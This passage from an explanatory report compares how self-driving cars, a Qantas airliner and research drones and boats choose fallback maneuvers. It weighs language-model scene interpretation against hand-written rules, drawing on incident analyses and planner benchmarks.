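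In hindsight, several simple checks could have fixed the flaw or reduced its effect. The ATSB mentions limiting how fast each sensor's value could change, testing whether a value was within a sensible range, and comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It also thought engineers could probably have found the flaw beforehand by testing every kind of input in each mode of the filter, especially as it switched between modes. Such testing would be impractical for a whole flight control system, but much easier for a change to one small part. General testing was unlikely to find the flaw, because nobody would have thought to simulate two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem.

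Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The revised filter also checks for readings that jump back and forth, and if a unit produces them, the filter rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. Airbus then reviewed how the computers handled other measurements from the same units. It found other, less serious weaknesses that could matter only if another unit was already not working.

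## Experiments on choosing a fallback by context

After their incidents, Airbus, Uber and Pony.ai fixed the particular rules or checks that had gone wrong. These fixes address situations that engineers already know about. Several research groups have tried a more general approach, in which a large model interprets the scene and chooses the fallback maneuver. Most use *language models*, which learn from enormous amounts of text, or *vision-language models*, which also accept images. The researchers hope this broad training covers situations missing from a robot's own data, such as a landing pad on fire.

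The most complete systems of this kind steer drones and boats. For cars, there is more evidence on the related question of whether hand-written or learned planners cope better with rare scenes.

### How a fast alarm buys time for a slow model

A large model may need several seconds to answer, and a moving vehicle can become unsafe in that time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to account for this delay.

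It starts with a fast detector. Software lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model converts the list into an *embedding*, a long row of numbers that places descriptions with similar meanings close together. The detector compares this embedding with stored ones from ordinary trips. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

*s* = −max cos(*e*, *eᵢ*),

where *e* is the embedding of the current scene and the *eᵢ* are the stored ones. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a high score means that the robot has no similar scene on file. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below. On a computer suitable for a drone, all this takes about a twentieth of a second.

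The alarm starts a large language model, which receives a description of the scene and a short list of options. The model can let the robot carry on or send it to one of several recovery areas that engineers chose beforehand.

Meanwhile, the planner computes one path to each recovery area and makes all the paths coincide for as long as the model might take to answer. The robot follows this shared stretch, so it can still take any of the paths when the answer arrives. In practice, it usually slows down on this stretch. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will then reach the area the model picked if the answer comes within the allotted time and the robot moves as the planner's equations predict.

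Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 25 mph when the alarm flags something strange 200 feet ahead, and the car must remain able to stop before reaching it by braking at 0.3 g. If the model responds within 1.5 seconds, the car travels 55 feet and still has twice the distance it needs to stop, so it does not have to slow down while it waits. If the response takes 19 seconds, the car has to slow to between 5 and 6 mph, which on a busy road is not much better than stopping in its lane.

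In 500 simulated drone flights testing AESOP, Sinha and colleagues assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. With AESOP, the drone reached the recovery area the model had picked in every flight, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the delay and 15% for one that began planning only after detecting the danger. But when they queried GPT-4 from the drone's real computer, it took 19 seconds on average to answer. For the flight tests they used the weaker GPT-3.5, which took about three seconds.

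The 100% figure also doesn't measure whether the model picked the right area. Sinha and colleagues tested judgment separately, using written descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, without step-by-step reasoning, called for one in 97% of the dangerous scenes but also in more than half of the harmless ones.

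For cars, the researchers tested only anomaly detection. They staged scenes in the driving simulator CARLA based on real mistakes by self-driving cars, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. The best detector caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, but it worked from a perfect list of the objects present. A detector that worked directly from images did nearly as well until the researchers removed the test routes from its stored scenes. Its false alarm rate then rose from 5% to 57% because it treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

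Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a taxi. If a robotaxi came across, say, one new ordinary scene a minute, it would slow down for no reason three times an hour. If the large model then wrongly triggered a fallback in a tenth of these cases, the car would make a needless stop about every three hours. A stricter threshold would reduce this but miss more real dangers.

### Preparing the fallback in advance

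*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that does most of the slow work before the alarm. While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a description such as "empty flat roof", and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists dangers to expect in such surroundings, for example high temperatures or people nearby. These queries take 4 to 16 seconds each.

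After an alarm, the FORTRESS system only has to check the stored places and plan a route. It treats a place as dangerous if the description of the objects there is closer in meaning to a listed danger than descriptions of safe scenes usually are. The check takes about a hundredth of a second and the planning takes 1.3 seconds. The system can recognize a ladder as harmless and a person on a ladder as a hazard without any examples of accidents in its data.

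In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a rooftop more than 90% of the time. A planner adapted from AESOP sometimes planned paths to roofs with people or fire trucks on them, because it avoided obstacles without accounting for what they were. Another planner kept four meters away from every object and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues built both comparison planners from earlier work, so the original developers did not tune them.

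The road-vehicle tests used written scene descriptions. With its best embedding model, FORTRESS detected 83% of the dangerous scenes and cleared 98% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly whether each scene was safe, flagged every dangerous scene but also 77% of the safe ones. The FORTRESS result depends on the choice of embedding model. The one that did best on road scenes was among the worst on data from a walking robot at a construction site, and a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

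Preparing in advance is also harder for a car than for a drone above a city. Marking the places took about six seconds. A car at 25 mph travels more than 200 feet in that time, so it may have passed a free space at the curb before the coordinates are ready. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles only fixed destinations and cannot, for example, merge into a lane of moving traffic, which a car often has to do to pull over from the middle of a busy road.

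### Choosing from a short list on the water

Some of the same researchers then helped to test a vision-language model on a real boat. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), Christensen, Tufte and colleagues describe a system for the time between an alarm and a remote operator taking over. Earlier studies had found that operators can need more than 20 seconds to take over.

The software identifies open water in the camera image and draws numbered paths that stay within it. The model then picks one number or has the boat hold its position, which is the default if the model is uncertain. The model therefore cannot invent a maneuver, but it can still choose a bad one from the list. The boat moves at one knot, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

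Christensen and colleagues collected 40 harbor scenes with a fire, a person in the water, a warning sign or a flag signaling divers below. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene.

| Method | Choice acceptable to the judges | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (a version of GPT-5) | 68% | 16 seconds |
| Faster setting of the same model | 60% | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | None |
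| Always hold position | 45% | None |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a model and fixed fallback rules. The model did better, but the test used only 40 scenes and the margins of error overlap. The researchers also picked the best of many models using the same scenes they report results on, which inflates its score. Even this model chose something the judges did not accept in about a third of the scenes.

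The models were better at describing a scene and suggesting a response than at turning that response into a particular path. The best descriptions scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying the hazard, explaining it and suggesting a sensible response.

Small cues caused most of the errors. About 64% of the answers on diver flags scored in the lowest quarter for understanding, compared with 1% of those on fires. Some models mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy but still advised the boat to slow down and keep clear. An operator reading that advice would have no reason to suspect that the model had missed the divers.

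Two studies of drones in 2026 show how much the delay depends on hardware. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), which used simulated flights with badly degraded camera images, the fastest model answered in 0.7 seconds but was unreliable. The slowest, with 11 billion parameters, took almost six seconds but gave the best results because the drone could backtrack to make up for the delay. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on limited hardware. A model of the same size took more than 31 seconds, and drones crashed before its advice arrived, while a small model completed 80% of its missions. A company choosing a model for a car therefore has to consider how fast it runs on the car's computer as well as how good its decisions are.

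### Rule-based and learned planners

The experiments above leave the vehicle's ordinary motion planning to conventional software. Other studies compare whole planners and show whether learned components or hand-written rules handle scenes the designers did not expect better, though they do not test fallback maneuvers specifically.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 out of 100 in traffic that reacted to the car. The best learned planner scored 72, lower than the 77 scored by a simple car-following rule more than 20 years old.

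PDM-Closed generates 15 proposals from the center of the current lane by combining five speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, assuming that everyone else will continue at constant speed. Then it scores the proposals for safety, progress and comfort and drives the best one. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, a hand-written rule overrides it with an emergency stop.

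The simulator gave every planner a perfect map and the true position of every object, so the result did not cover perception errors. The scoring formula in PDM-Closed was also very similar to the benchmark's.

The ordinary scenes in nuPlan suited PDM-Closed, a planner that cannot change lanes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, therefore added obstacles, crashed cars, jaywalkers and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. On the resulting 80 scenarios, called interPlan, PDM-Closed's score dropped to 42, and the best learned planners scored only 25. Nearly all the planners scored zero at accident sites.

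Hallgarten and colleagues then used a language model to direct PDM-Closed. Once a second, the model picked a behavior from a list, such as merging left, overtaking or waiting, and the rule-based planner worked out the exact path. This raised the score to 53, while a language model that planned the path alone scored at most 22. But the combination sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck, and its choices often contradicted its own analysis of the scene. In the lane-change scenarios, it reached the right lane 43% of the time, which PDM-Closed never did. However, it avoided collisions in only 87% of those scenarios, compared with 100% for PDM-Closed.

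A planner that stops safely in front of an accident and stays there scores zero, the same as one that crashes into it. This scoring is reasonable for a test of driving, but it cannot show whether stopping was the right fallback, which is much the same question San Francisco and Cruise disagreed about.

These results are out of date, because learned planners have improved a great deal. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by trial and error in simulation that came within two points of PDM-Closed on nuPlan. In *G2DP* (2026), a learned planner scores about 62 on interPlan. That benchmark has grown since 2024, so the score may not be exactly comparable with the earlier 42.

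In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) found that rules still had an advantage in road work zones. They reconstructed 2,201 scenes from dashcam videos in 17 American cities and ran planners trained on ordinary nuPlan data in them. One learned planner made little progress, and another collided in 39% of the scenes with reactive traffic. A learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism did best, but every kind of planner struggled to make the lane changes that temporary barriers required.

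In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested planners using learned rather than perfect perception. He kept the perception of UniAD, a system trained to drive from camera images, and replaced only its planner with each of 16 textbook rule-based methods. Nine did better than the original planner and seven did worse. The best one hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner, but it did no better than UniAD's planner when another car steered straight at the vehicle.

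The table gives each kind of planner's best score out of 100 in these comparisons, with reactive traffic where available.

| Test | Source | Rules only | Learned | Learned part plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, 2023 | Dauner and colleagues | 92 | 72 | 92 |
| nuPlan, scores listed in 2026 | Look | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| interPlan, 2024 | Hallgarten and colleagues | 42 | 25 | 53 |
| Work zones, 2026 | Ghosh and colleagues | 54 | 40 | 60 |
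| Camera-based simulation, 2026 | Look | 42 | 45 | Not tested |

The gap has nearly closed on ordinary scenes, but the ranking on rare ones depends on the test, and no planner comes close to a full score. The combined planners rank first or tie for first in every test that included them, though often by only a few points.

The low scores of "rules only" on rare scenes may also be due more to PDM-Closed than to rules in general. *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that such benchmarks partly reflect the limits of that planner, which sticks to its lane by design. The paper's improved rule-based planner can change its route and clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. Similarly, the learned planners did badly in work zones partly because their training data contained few of them.

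Look's experiment is the most useful for explaining crashes because it separates what the software detected from how the planner responded. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. The other 151 runs are less conclusive because either component could have caused the failure.

### Objections and the case for a hand-written check

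The most obvious objection to letting a model choose the fallback is delay. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent. AESOP and FORTRESS address this well by slowing down and preparing in advance, but both need some warning. Cruise's car had little warning before it hit the pedestrian, but it could have stood still afterwards while a model decided whether to pull over.

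The worst delay may matter more than the average. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested language models in a car's control system and found some average response times tolerable. But the slowest answers were too slow, some models refused to answer, and others steered when the request concerned only speed. Thirty trials are enough to show that these failures occur, but too few to show how often. AESOP's guarantee no longer holds when an answer arrives late, and Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do then. It would need a default, which would be another fixed rule.

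Wrong answers are harder to deal with because a model can describe the scene fluently and still be mistaken. In *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025), the best model matched the reference maneuver in 94% of its decisions on dangerous driving scenes. That is a strong result for a general-purpose model, but at that rate a fleet would still get about 60 of every thousand such decisions wrong.

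Language models are also harder to certify than hand-written rules, which engineers can test on a track, because nobody can list all the scenes a model might receive. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual practice for safety-critical machines, in which a capable but unproven controller may act only while a monitor confirms that conditions are within known limits. Otherwise, a simple, well-understood controller takes over. By contrast, systems built on large models typically lack both the defined limits and a verified fallback.

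Many designers respond by putting a hand-written check around the learned part. In *Reason--Imagine--Act* (2026), a language model makes the driving decisions, but a fixed rule replaces its choice with a safe fallback when the measured risk is too high. The published procedure runs the language model before this rule, so the rule doesn't protect against a late answer. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for robots that run out of acceptable actions: a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance, then backing up, replanning and finally calling a human. It also argues that developers should report how often a robot uses each fallback as well as how often it collides, because a robot that is safe only by constantly stopping is not useful.

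*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the opposite arrangement. PDM-Closed drives as long as it finds an acceptable proposal, and a learned planner takes over when every proposal scores zero. This reserves the learned planner for scenes that the rules cannot handle, but its errors are most dangerous in those scenes, and no rule is left to catch them.

A hand-written check can fail too. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure of sensors, models or timing can defeat both the permission to act and the fallback, much as one lost link disabled several of Cruise's backups at once. A check based only on geometry can also approve a dangerous choice. On Christensen's boat, the filter for open water would have accepted a path over a diver.

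A more modest option is to let the model make the car more careful, never less. *Vision and Language* (2026) recommends this for hazard detection, where matching images to written descriptions worked better as a conservative warning layer than as a standalone detector. Such a layer could hold a car in place after a suspicious bump. Someone would still have to specify what "careful" means on each kind of road, since staying stopped was dangerous on Wuhan's expressways.

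Learned selection can also help without making the final decision. *AlpaSafe* (2026) uses a learned model to choose among eight paths that a driving model has proposed. The learned model picked the best path 11 percentage points more often than the default did, but it reduced risk only slightly. The experiment used stored outcomes and did not test what happens when the car repeats the choice from moment to moment.

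### How close the tests come to the street

The work zones of Ghosh and colleagues come closest to real conditions because they began as ordinary drives past real barriers. Even there, the planners received the position of each cone and vehicle from the reconstruction instead of having to detect it. Researchers thought up most of the other rare scenes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), for instance, adds 80 scenarios to interPlan by applying eight templates to ten base scenes, so the additions test a planner on only eight kinds of surprise.

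In most of these tests, the strange object is also in plain view, unlike the people whom the Cruise and Zoox cars lost track of. AESOP's detector scores one moment at a time, so it would need a record of recent events to detect that someone had vanished right before a bump. A language model could very likely draw the right conclusion from a description of those events, but the car's software would first have to generate that description.

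None of the experiments cover what a vehicle should do after it has hit someone. Ganai and colleagues mention recovery during a collision only as future work.

A dark traffic light is a more promising case because it is easy to see and a model could use news of a power cut to interpret it. In the December 2025 blackout, a model might have answered many of the questions that Waymo's cars sent to overloaded staff. The model would have to run in the car, though. The GPT models in the AESOP tests ran in a data center, and a car that depended on one could not use it after losing its data link, which is when Cruise's stranded cars would have needed it.

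The experiments also test one vehicle at a time. Cars running the same model make the same errors, so if the model's output was wrong for a scene that appeared all over a city at once, many cars could stall together, as they did under a shared hand-written rule.

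## Learned component or hand-written rule: the cases compared

A model that interprets the scene can improve a fallback maneuver only if misreading the scene caused the problem, which was not the case in several of the incidents. The table compares the ten main cases, with "Unknown" marking what a company redacted or has not disclosed.

| Case | Trigger | What the software had registered | From a learned component? | Response | Right for that information? | What a person would have noticed | What ended it |
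|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas, 2008 | Two false sensor spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Angle of attack of 26° (really about 2°) | No | Pushed the nose down | Yes | Normal, level flight | The false value faded |
| Uber, 2018 | Collision predicted 1.2 seconds ahead | A bicycle in the car's path, after several wrong labels and paths | Labels very probably, paths partly | Held back the brakes, then slowed gradually | No | Someone walking across the road | The impact |
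| Pony.ai, 2021 | Diagnostic check | Unreliable location data (false) | No | Shut down the driving system | No | A car that was where it should be | The car hit a sign |
| Cruise police stop, April 2022 | Order from staff | Unknown, but staff knew about the police | Unknown | Pulled over across the intersection | Yes, by Cruise's standard for a safe place | An officer who expected the car to stay | The car parked |
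| Cruise stall, June 2022 | Lost contact with a server | No link (correct) | Almost certainly not | Stopped in traffic, exact rule unknown | Doubtful | A working car blocking the street | Remote and manual recovery |
| Cruise stall, August 2023 | A pedestrian touched one car, by Cruise's later account | Unknown | Unknown | Waited for an advisor | At first, yes | A harmless touch, if that account is right | The cars drove on after 15 minutes |
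| Cruise dragging, October 2023 | Collision | Small object hit by the car's side, and no acceptable stopping place yet | Partly, extent unknown | Pulled over | By Cruise's design, yes | A bump, right after a pedestrian vanished | A wheel speed check |
| Zoox, May 2025 | None: the car resumed its turn | Nobody close by | Probably | Drove on | Yes | A thump and a missing scooter | The car finished its turn and stopped |
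| Waymo, December 2025 | Dark traffic signals | Dead signal (correct, as far as anyone knows) | Probably | Waited for confirmation | For one car, yes; for hundreds, no | A power cut across the district | Late answers and manual retrieval |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely | Stopped in lane | Unknown | Fast traffic coming up behind | Police and staff cleared the cars |

Machine learning had no part in the Qantas and Pony.ai incidents. It probably contributed to several others, but in most of those only the company knows how much. In the June 2022 stall and the 2025 blackout, the software seems to have had correct information, so better recognition of the street would not have got the vehicles moving again.

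None of the ten cases shows evidence that the software detected and corrected its own mistake. Even the dragging ended because another check wrongly classified the pedestrian's body as a sensor fault.

### Two counterfactual tests

One can identify what caused the harm by considering what would have prevented it. An *information test* keeps the rule the same and checks whether correct information would have prevented the harm. A *rule test* keeps the information the same, including any errors, and checks whether a different rule would have prevented it.

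| Case | Information test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas | Yes | Yes for the rule that filtered the readings, but hardly for the stall protection itself |
| Uber | Yes: with her path predicted, ordinary braking was enough | Probably: full braking at 1.2 seconds might have stopped the car just short of her |
| Pony.ai | Yes: no alarm, no shutdown | Probably: a controlled stop instead of a shutdown |
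| Cruise police stop | No: staff knew what was happening | Yes: tell the officer before moving |
| Cruise, June 2022 | No: the link really was down | Probably, for cars that could have driven on without advice |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Unknown | Probably: a time limit on waiting |
| Cruise dragging | Yes: a frontal impact called for an emergency stop | Yes: stay put after contact until a human approves |
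| Zoox | Very probably: the car had just braked for the rider | Yes: stay put if a nearby person drops out of tracking |
| Waymo | No: the cars read the signals correctly | Yes: cross as at a four-way stop without asking |
| Baidu | Unknown | Probably, if the cars could still drive |

In the Cruise dragging and the Zoox, Pony.ai and Uber cases, correct information would have prevented the harm, or probably would have, and so would a better rule. The harm required both false information and a rule that acted on it. The dragging can't be divided into a share due to each, because correcting either one would have prevented all of it. Cruise did not say in its recall filing which of the two it had corrected.

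The two tests also do not separate learned components from hand-written rules. Uber's hand-written rule of discarding an object's tracking history whenever its label changed produced much of the false information about the pedestrian's path. In the Qantas A330, one hand-written rule turned a brief spike into a false angle of attack, and another pushed the nose down in response. Whether the Qantas case passes the rule test depends on which of these two counts as "the rule".

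The rule test is easy to pass in hindsight, since after any crash someone can write a rule that would have prevented it. A fairer test would also count the problems the rule would cause on other days. Koopman's ban on moving after hitting a person does well on that test because it would rarely apply; Cruise's incident reports contained only five collisions with pedestrians. Uber removed its braking delay without seeing more false alarms, at least on its slow test loop. A time limit on waiting looks worse. It might have cleared North Beach sooner in August 2023, but a car that moves off because nobody has answered could drag a person it has hit.

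### A missing hazard analysis

Koopman is more concerned with whether anyone had worked out beforehand how the car might hurt people than with which component failed. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and show how the design prevents or limits each one. He warns that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override this work. He also regards map errors as inevitable, so a car has to be safe when its map is wrong.

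He criticizes the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned for changing its standard of comparison. The report held the car to the standard of a highly proficient robot when it accepted that the car sped up toward a pedestrian because its software had predicted with high confidence that she would be gone. It then excused the car for not predicting a collision between two road users it was tracking. It judged the braking against a human driver's reaction time. For the dragging, it treated the car as an immature machine that could not be expected to recognize a person in its camera image.

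The Qantas accident is the best reply to Koopman. Airbus had analyzed the hazard by methods that met the standards of the time and had identified the dangerous nose-down command, but it missed only one way that command could arise. Street traffic has far more combinations of events that can cause a hazard than a flight control computer does, and no list will include them all.

However, engineers don't need to list every cause of a hazard. "The car moves while someone is underneath" is an obvious hazard that engineers can identify without imagining a Nissan that throws a pedestrian into the next lane. A ban on moving works however the person got there. Airbus instead relied on a calculation that the known causes were extremely rare, and an unknown cause could invalidate that calculation. Hazard analysis is therefore most useful when it leads to a safeguard that does not depend on the cause.

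### Missing judgment

Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former Navy fighter pilot and NHTSA adviser, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that neural networks make estimates but cannot assess whether an estimate is good enough to act on. A person who is unsure can allow for that uncertainty, an ability she calls judgment under uncertainty.

Cummings's main example is a Cruise crash from June 2022. The car was turning left in front of oncoming traffic when its software predicted that an approaching Prius would turn as well. The car braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius went straight and hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. She writes that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of a normal bus and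 rejected lidar data that showed the correct position.

She does not put all the blame on machine learning. She cites the Pony.ai crash as an example of human error moving from the driver to the programmer, whose mistake can stay hidden until the wrong moment.

Many of these failures could arguably have been avoided with something much simpler than judgment. Cummings herself notes that the Prius was going too fast to turn. A short calculation could have shown this, because a turn requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the turn. For example, a hypothetical car turning at 30 mph with a radius of 10 meters would need about 1.8 g, roughly twice what ordinary tires can provide. Pony.ai's check needed a sensible tolerance, and Waymo's cars needed data on where the power was out.

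Her claim that language models cannot cope with missing information is also out of date. In the AESOP tests, GPT-4 distinguished most of the dangerous scenes from the harmless ones, although it was given clear written descriptions. But her point about unreliable estimates fits the dragging well, because nothing in the published account suggests that Cruise's software adjusted for how poorly it was tracking the pedestrian.

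### Brittle rules

Alex Kendall, the head of the British company Wayve, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Wayve sells carmakers an *end-to-end* system, a single large network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that learning from data outperforms anything engineers can hand-code. He argues that a car has to generalize because every drive brings something new. His example from the day of the interview was a road worker rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing. Kendall also objects to adding a rule-based system to a learned one, which he says can produce "the worst of both worlds".

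Uber's crash is good evidence for his view. Its engineers had written a list of goals for each type of road user and left out crossing the street away from a crosswalk. A network trained on enough ordinary city driving would have had many examples of people doing that. The Cruise dragging also supports his view, since Cruise's rule reduced a confusing scene to the label "side".

Fallback maneuvers are hard for an end-to-end system, though. They have to work when the main computer loses power, which also shuts down any network running on it, so something simpler has to stop the car. Crashes are also rare in training data, and removing the hand-written rules would not have supplied the images of trapped pedestrians that Koopman thinks Cruise's training lacked. Kendall's examples of good learned behavior, edging forward at a blind turn and slowing down in fog, don't involve a collision or a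 failed part. When he gave the interview, Wayve was still developing its driverless products, so a human could take over in most of its cars.

According to IoT Insider, Wayve's competitors point out that learned behavior is also harder to explain after a crash. Kendall considers it naive to expect to trace the behavior of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. He may be right, but Pony.ai did trace its crash to a single check and corrected the code the same evening. With a learned planner, the company would have had to retrain the network and then test whether retraining had changed anything else.

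Kendall accepts part of this criticism. He says that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture itself has to be safe.

### Learned driving with a separate check

Waymo agrees with Kendall about much of ordinary driving. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company says it has replaced many specialized modules with fewer, larger models, so that the system learns what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". But it keeps a separate validation layer in the car, partly based on AI, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks unsafe ones. Vision-language models provide hints in unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash, but Waymo considers them too slow to control the car.

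Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo's post includes no test results to support this. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favor a company with Waymo's long head start.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, also defends a mixed design. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a set of core safety principles that engineers write down because they "don't need to be learned". Two of its leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give a mathematical reason for not relying on more data alone. A network's average error, or *loss*, falls roughly as

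loss ∝ *N*^(−α),

where *N* is the amount of training data or the size of the network and α is usually less than 0.1. With α = 0.1, reducing the loss by a factor of 10,000 would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data and an equally enlarged network, because (10⁴⁰)^0.1 = 10⁴.

They attribute the slow progress to rare events. They show that if the *i*-th most common situation has probability proportional to *i*^(−β), then α = (β − 1)/(2β), which gives 0.1 for β = 1.25. Their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road. If this scene has a tiny probability *p*, failing at it every time adds only about *p* to the average loss, so training does little to correct the failure. A car could therefore have an excellent average record and still fail every time someone is lying in front of it.

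The calculation is an argument against only collecting more data and building bigger networks, which Kendall does not propose. He says that unlimited data would be impractical and that Wayve looks for unusual scenes and its system's weak spots to focus training on them, an approach close to what Mobileye recommends.

A better objection to mixed designs is that most of the cars in the table already had one. Cruise combined learned prediction with hand-written collision responses, and Uber very probably combined learned labels with hand-written goals and braking limits. Mixing the two did not prevent the failures. In the Cruise dragging, the weak point was where the two met, because a very uncertain track was turned into a definite "side impact" there.

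The quality of a mixed design depends on what information its parts exchange. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose components share learned embeddings as well as explicit lists of objects and road features. The lists make safety checks possible, and the embeddings can carry details that the lists leave out. Waymo hasn't said whether the software that selects its fallback maneuvers uses both.

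A separate check is also less useful if it relies on the same faulty information as the planner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner proposes a dangerous path in one of 10,000 difficult scenes, and the check misses one in 100 of those paths. If the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million scenes. But if a tenth of the planner's errors happen because perception missed a person, and the check uses the same perception, it will miss all of those, and dangerous paths will get through about 11 times as often. A check on proposed paths also cannot help when a car causes harm by standing still, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.

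Designs that combine learned components with hand-written rules seem to be prevailing. *Compound AI*, published by Cruise's former owner GM, describes the whole industry as converging on them. But GM, Waymo, Mobileye and Wayve each have a commercial interest in the design they recommend.

### Whether the failures show a need for general intelligence

If prepared responses keep failing in situations nobody foresaw, perhaps safe driving requires general intelligence, meaning the ability to respond sensibly to almost any unfamiliar problem, as people can. Kendall comes close to this view when he says a car has to reason about things it has never seen. Schwiger, in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that even Mobileye is adding a level of understanding above its immediate driving decisions. Shashua, its chief executive, calls driving "a decision-making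 problem in a social environment".

The dragging is a poor example for this argument, though it is often the first one people think of. A one-sentence rule would have prevented it: after contact with a possible pedestrian, do not move until a human approves. The software could have followed that rule without determining what had happened to the pedestrian.

Mobileye's work also suggests that many rare scenes are within reach of narrower methods. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail of rare events huge but "enumerable". They use an AI agent called Meteor to examine a network's failures and propose an explanation, for example that it overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden. Meteor then searches a large video archive for similar scenes, with queries such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the network also does badly on those, they become training material, and a generative model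 can produce more. In mathematical terms, training minimizes the loss on the worst scenario the agent can name, averaged over many variations:

min over θ, max over *s* of E[loss(θ) | *s*],

where θ stands for the network's settings, *s* for a scenario such as "fallen rider", and E for the average.

A company could use Meteor to find cases like the one raised leg in front of Cruise's car. But Meteor only covers scenes that a camera might record, so it would probably not have found the causes of the mass stalls, such as a failed server or a long queue of unanswered requests. Engineers could have foreseen those causes without it, since a lost connection is among the most predictable faults in a connected car.

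The argument for general intelligence is stronger when the human in the one-sentence rule is unavailable. During the blackout, Waymo's cars followed the same kind of rule, waiting for confirmation before they crossed, and hundreds of them stood in traffic because staff could not keep up. If the link is down, a car could wait indefinitely. Smith also raises the possibility that staff answer but the car's software rejects everything they suggest. He was speculating about the blackout before Waymo had explained it, and Waymo's explanation does not mention such rejections.

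Waiting can also harm people outside the original event. TTD's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list from a federation of transport unions, includes an April 2023 incident in which an empty Cruise car blocked a fire engine. The engine got through only after a sanitation worker ran to move his parked truck. City officials wrote that the blockage slowed the response to a fire that injured people, but the list has no information on whether the delay made the injuries worse.

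Engineers can add exceptions for such cases, but each yes-or-no condition they add doubles the number of combinations to consider. Suppose the software in a stopped car has to check whether someone may be underneath, whether the remote link works, whether a remote agent is free, whether the car is on railway tracks, whether traffic is fast, and whether an emergency vehicle needs to pass. These six conditions have 64 combinations, which a team could review one by one, but ten conditions have 1,024. The software also has to assess each condition correctly, and some combinations have no good response, such as when someone may be under the car, an ambulance is behind it and the link is down.

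This problem is smaller for Koopman's ban than for Waymo's confirmation rule because the ban would apply far less often. A blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once, while collisions with pedestrians mostly involve one car at a time. The exceptions would be a major earthquake or people deliberately touching cars to strand them, which is roughly what Cruise said happened in North Beach. In those situations the ban would also cause stalls, and a car that could determine on its own whether anyone was hurt would be a real improvement.

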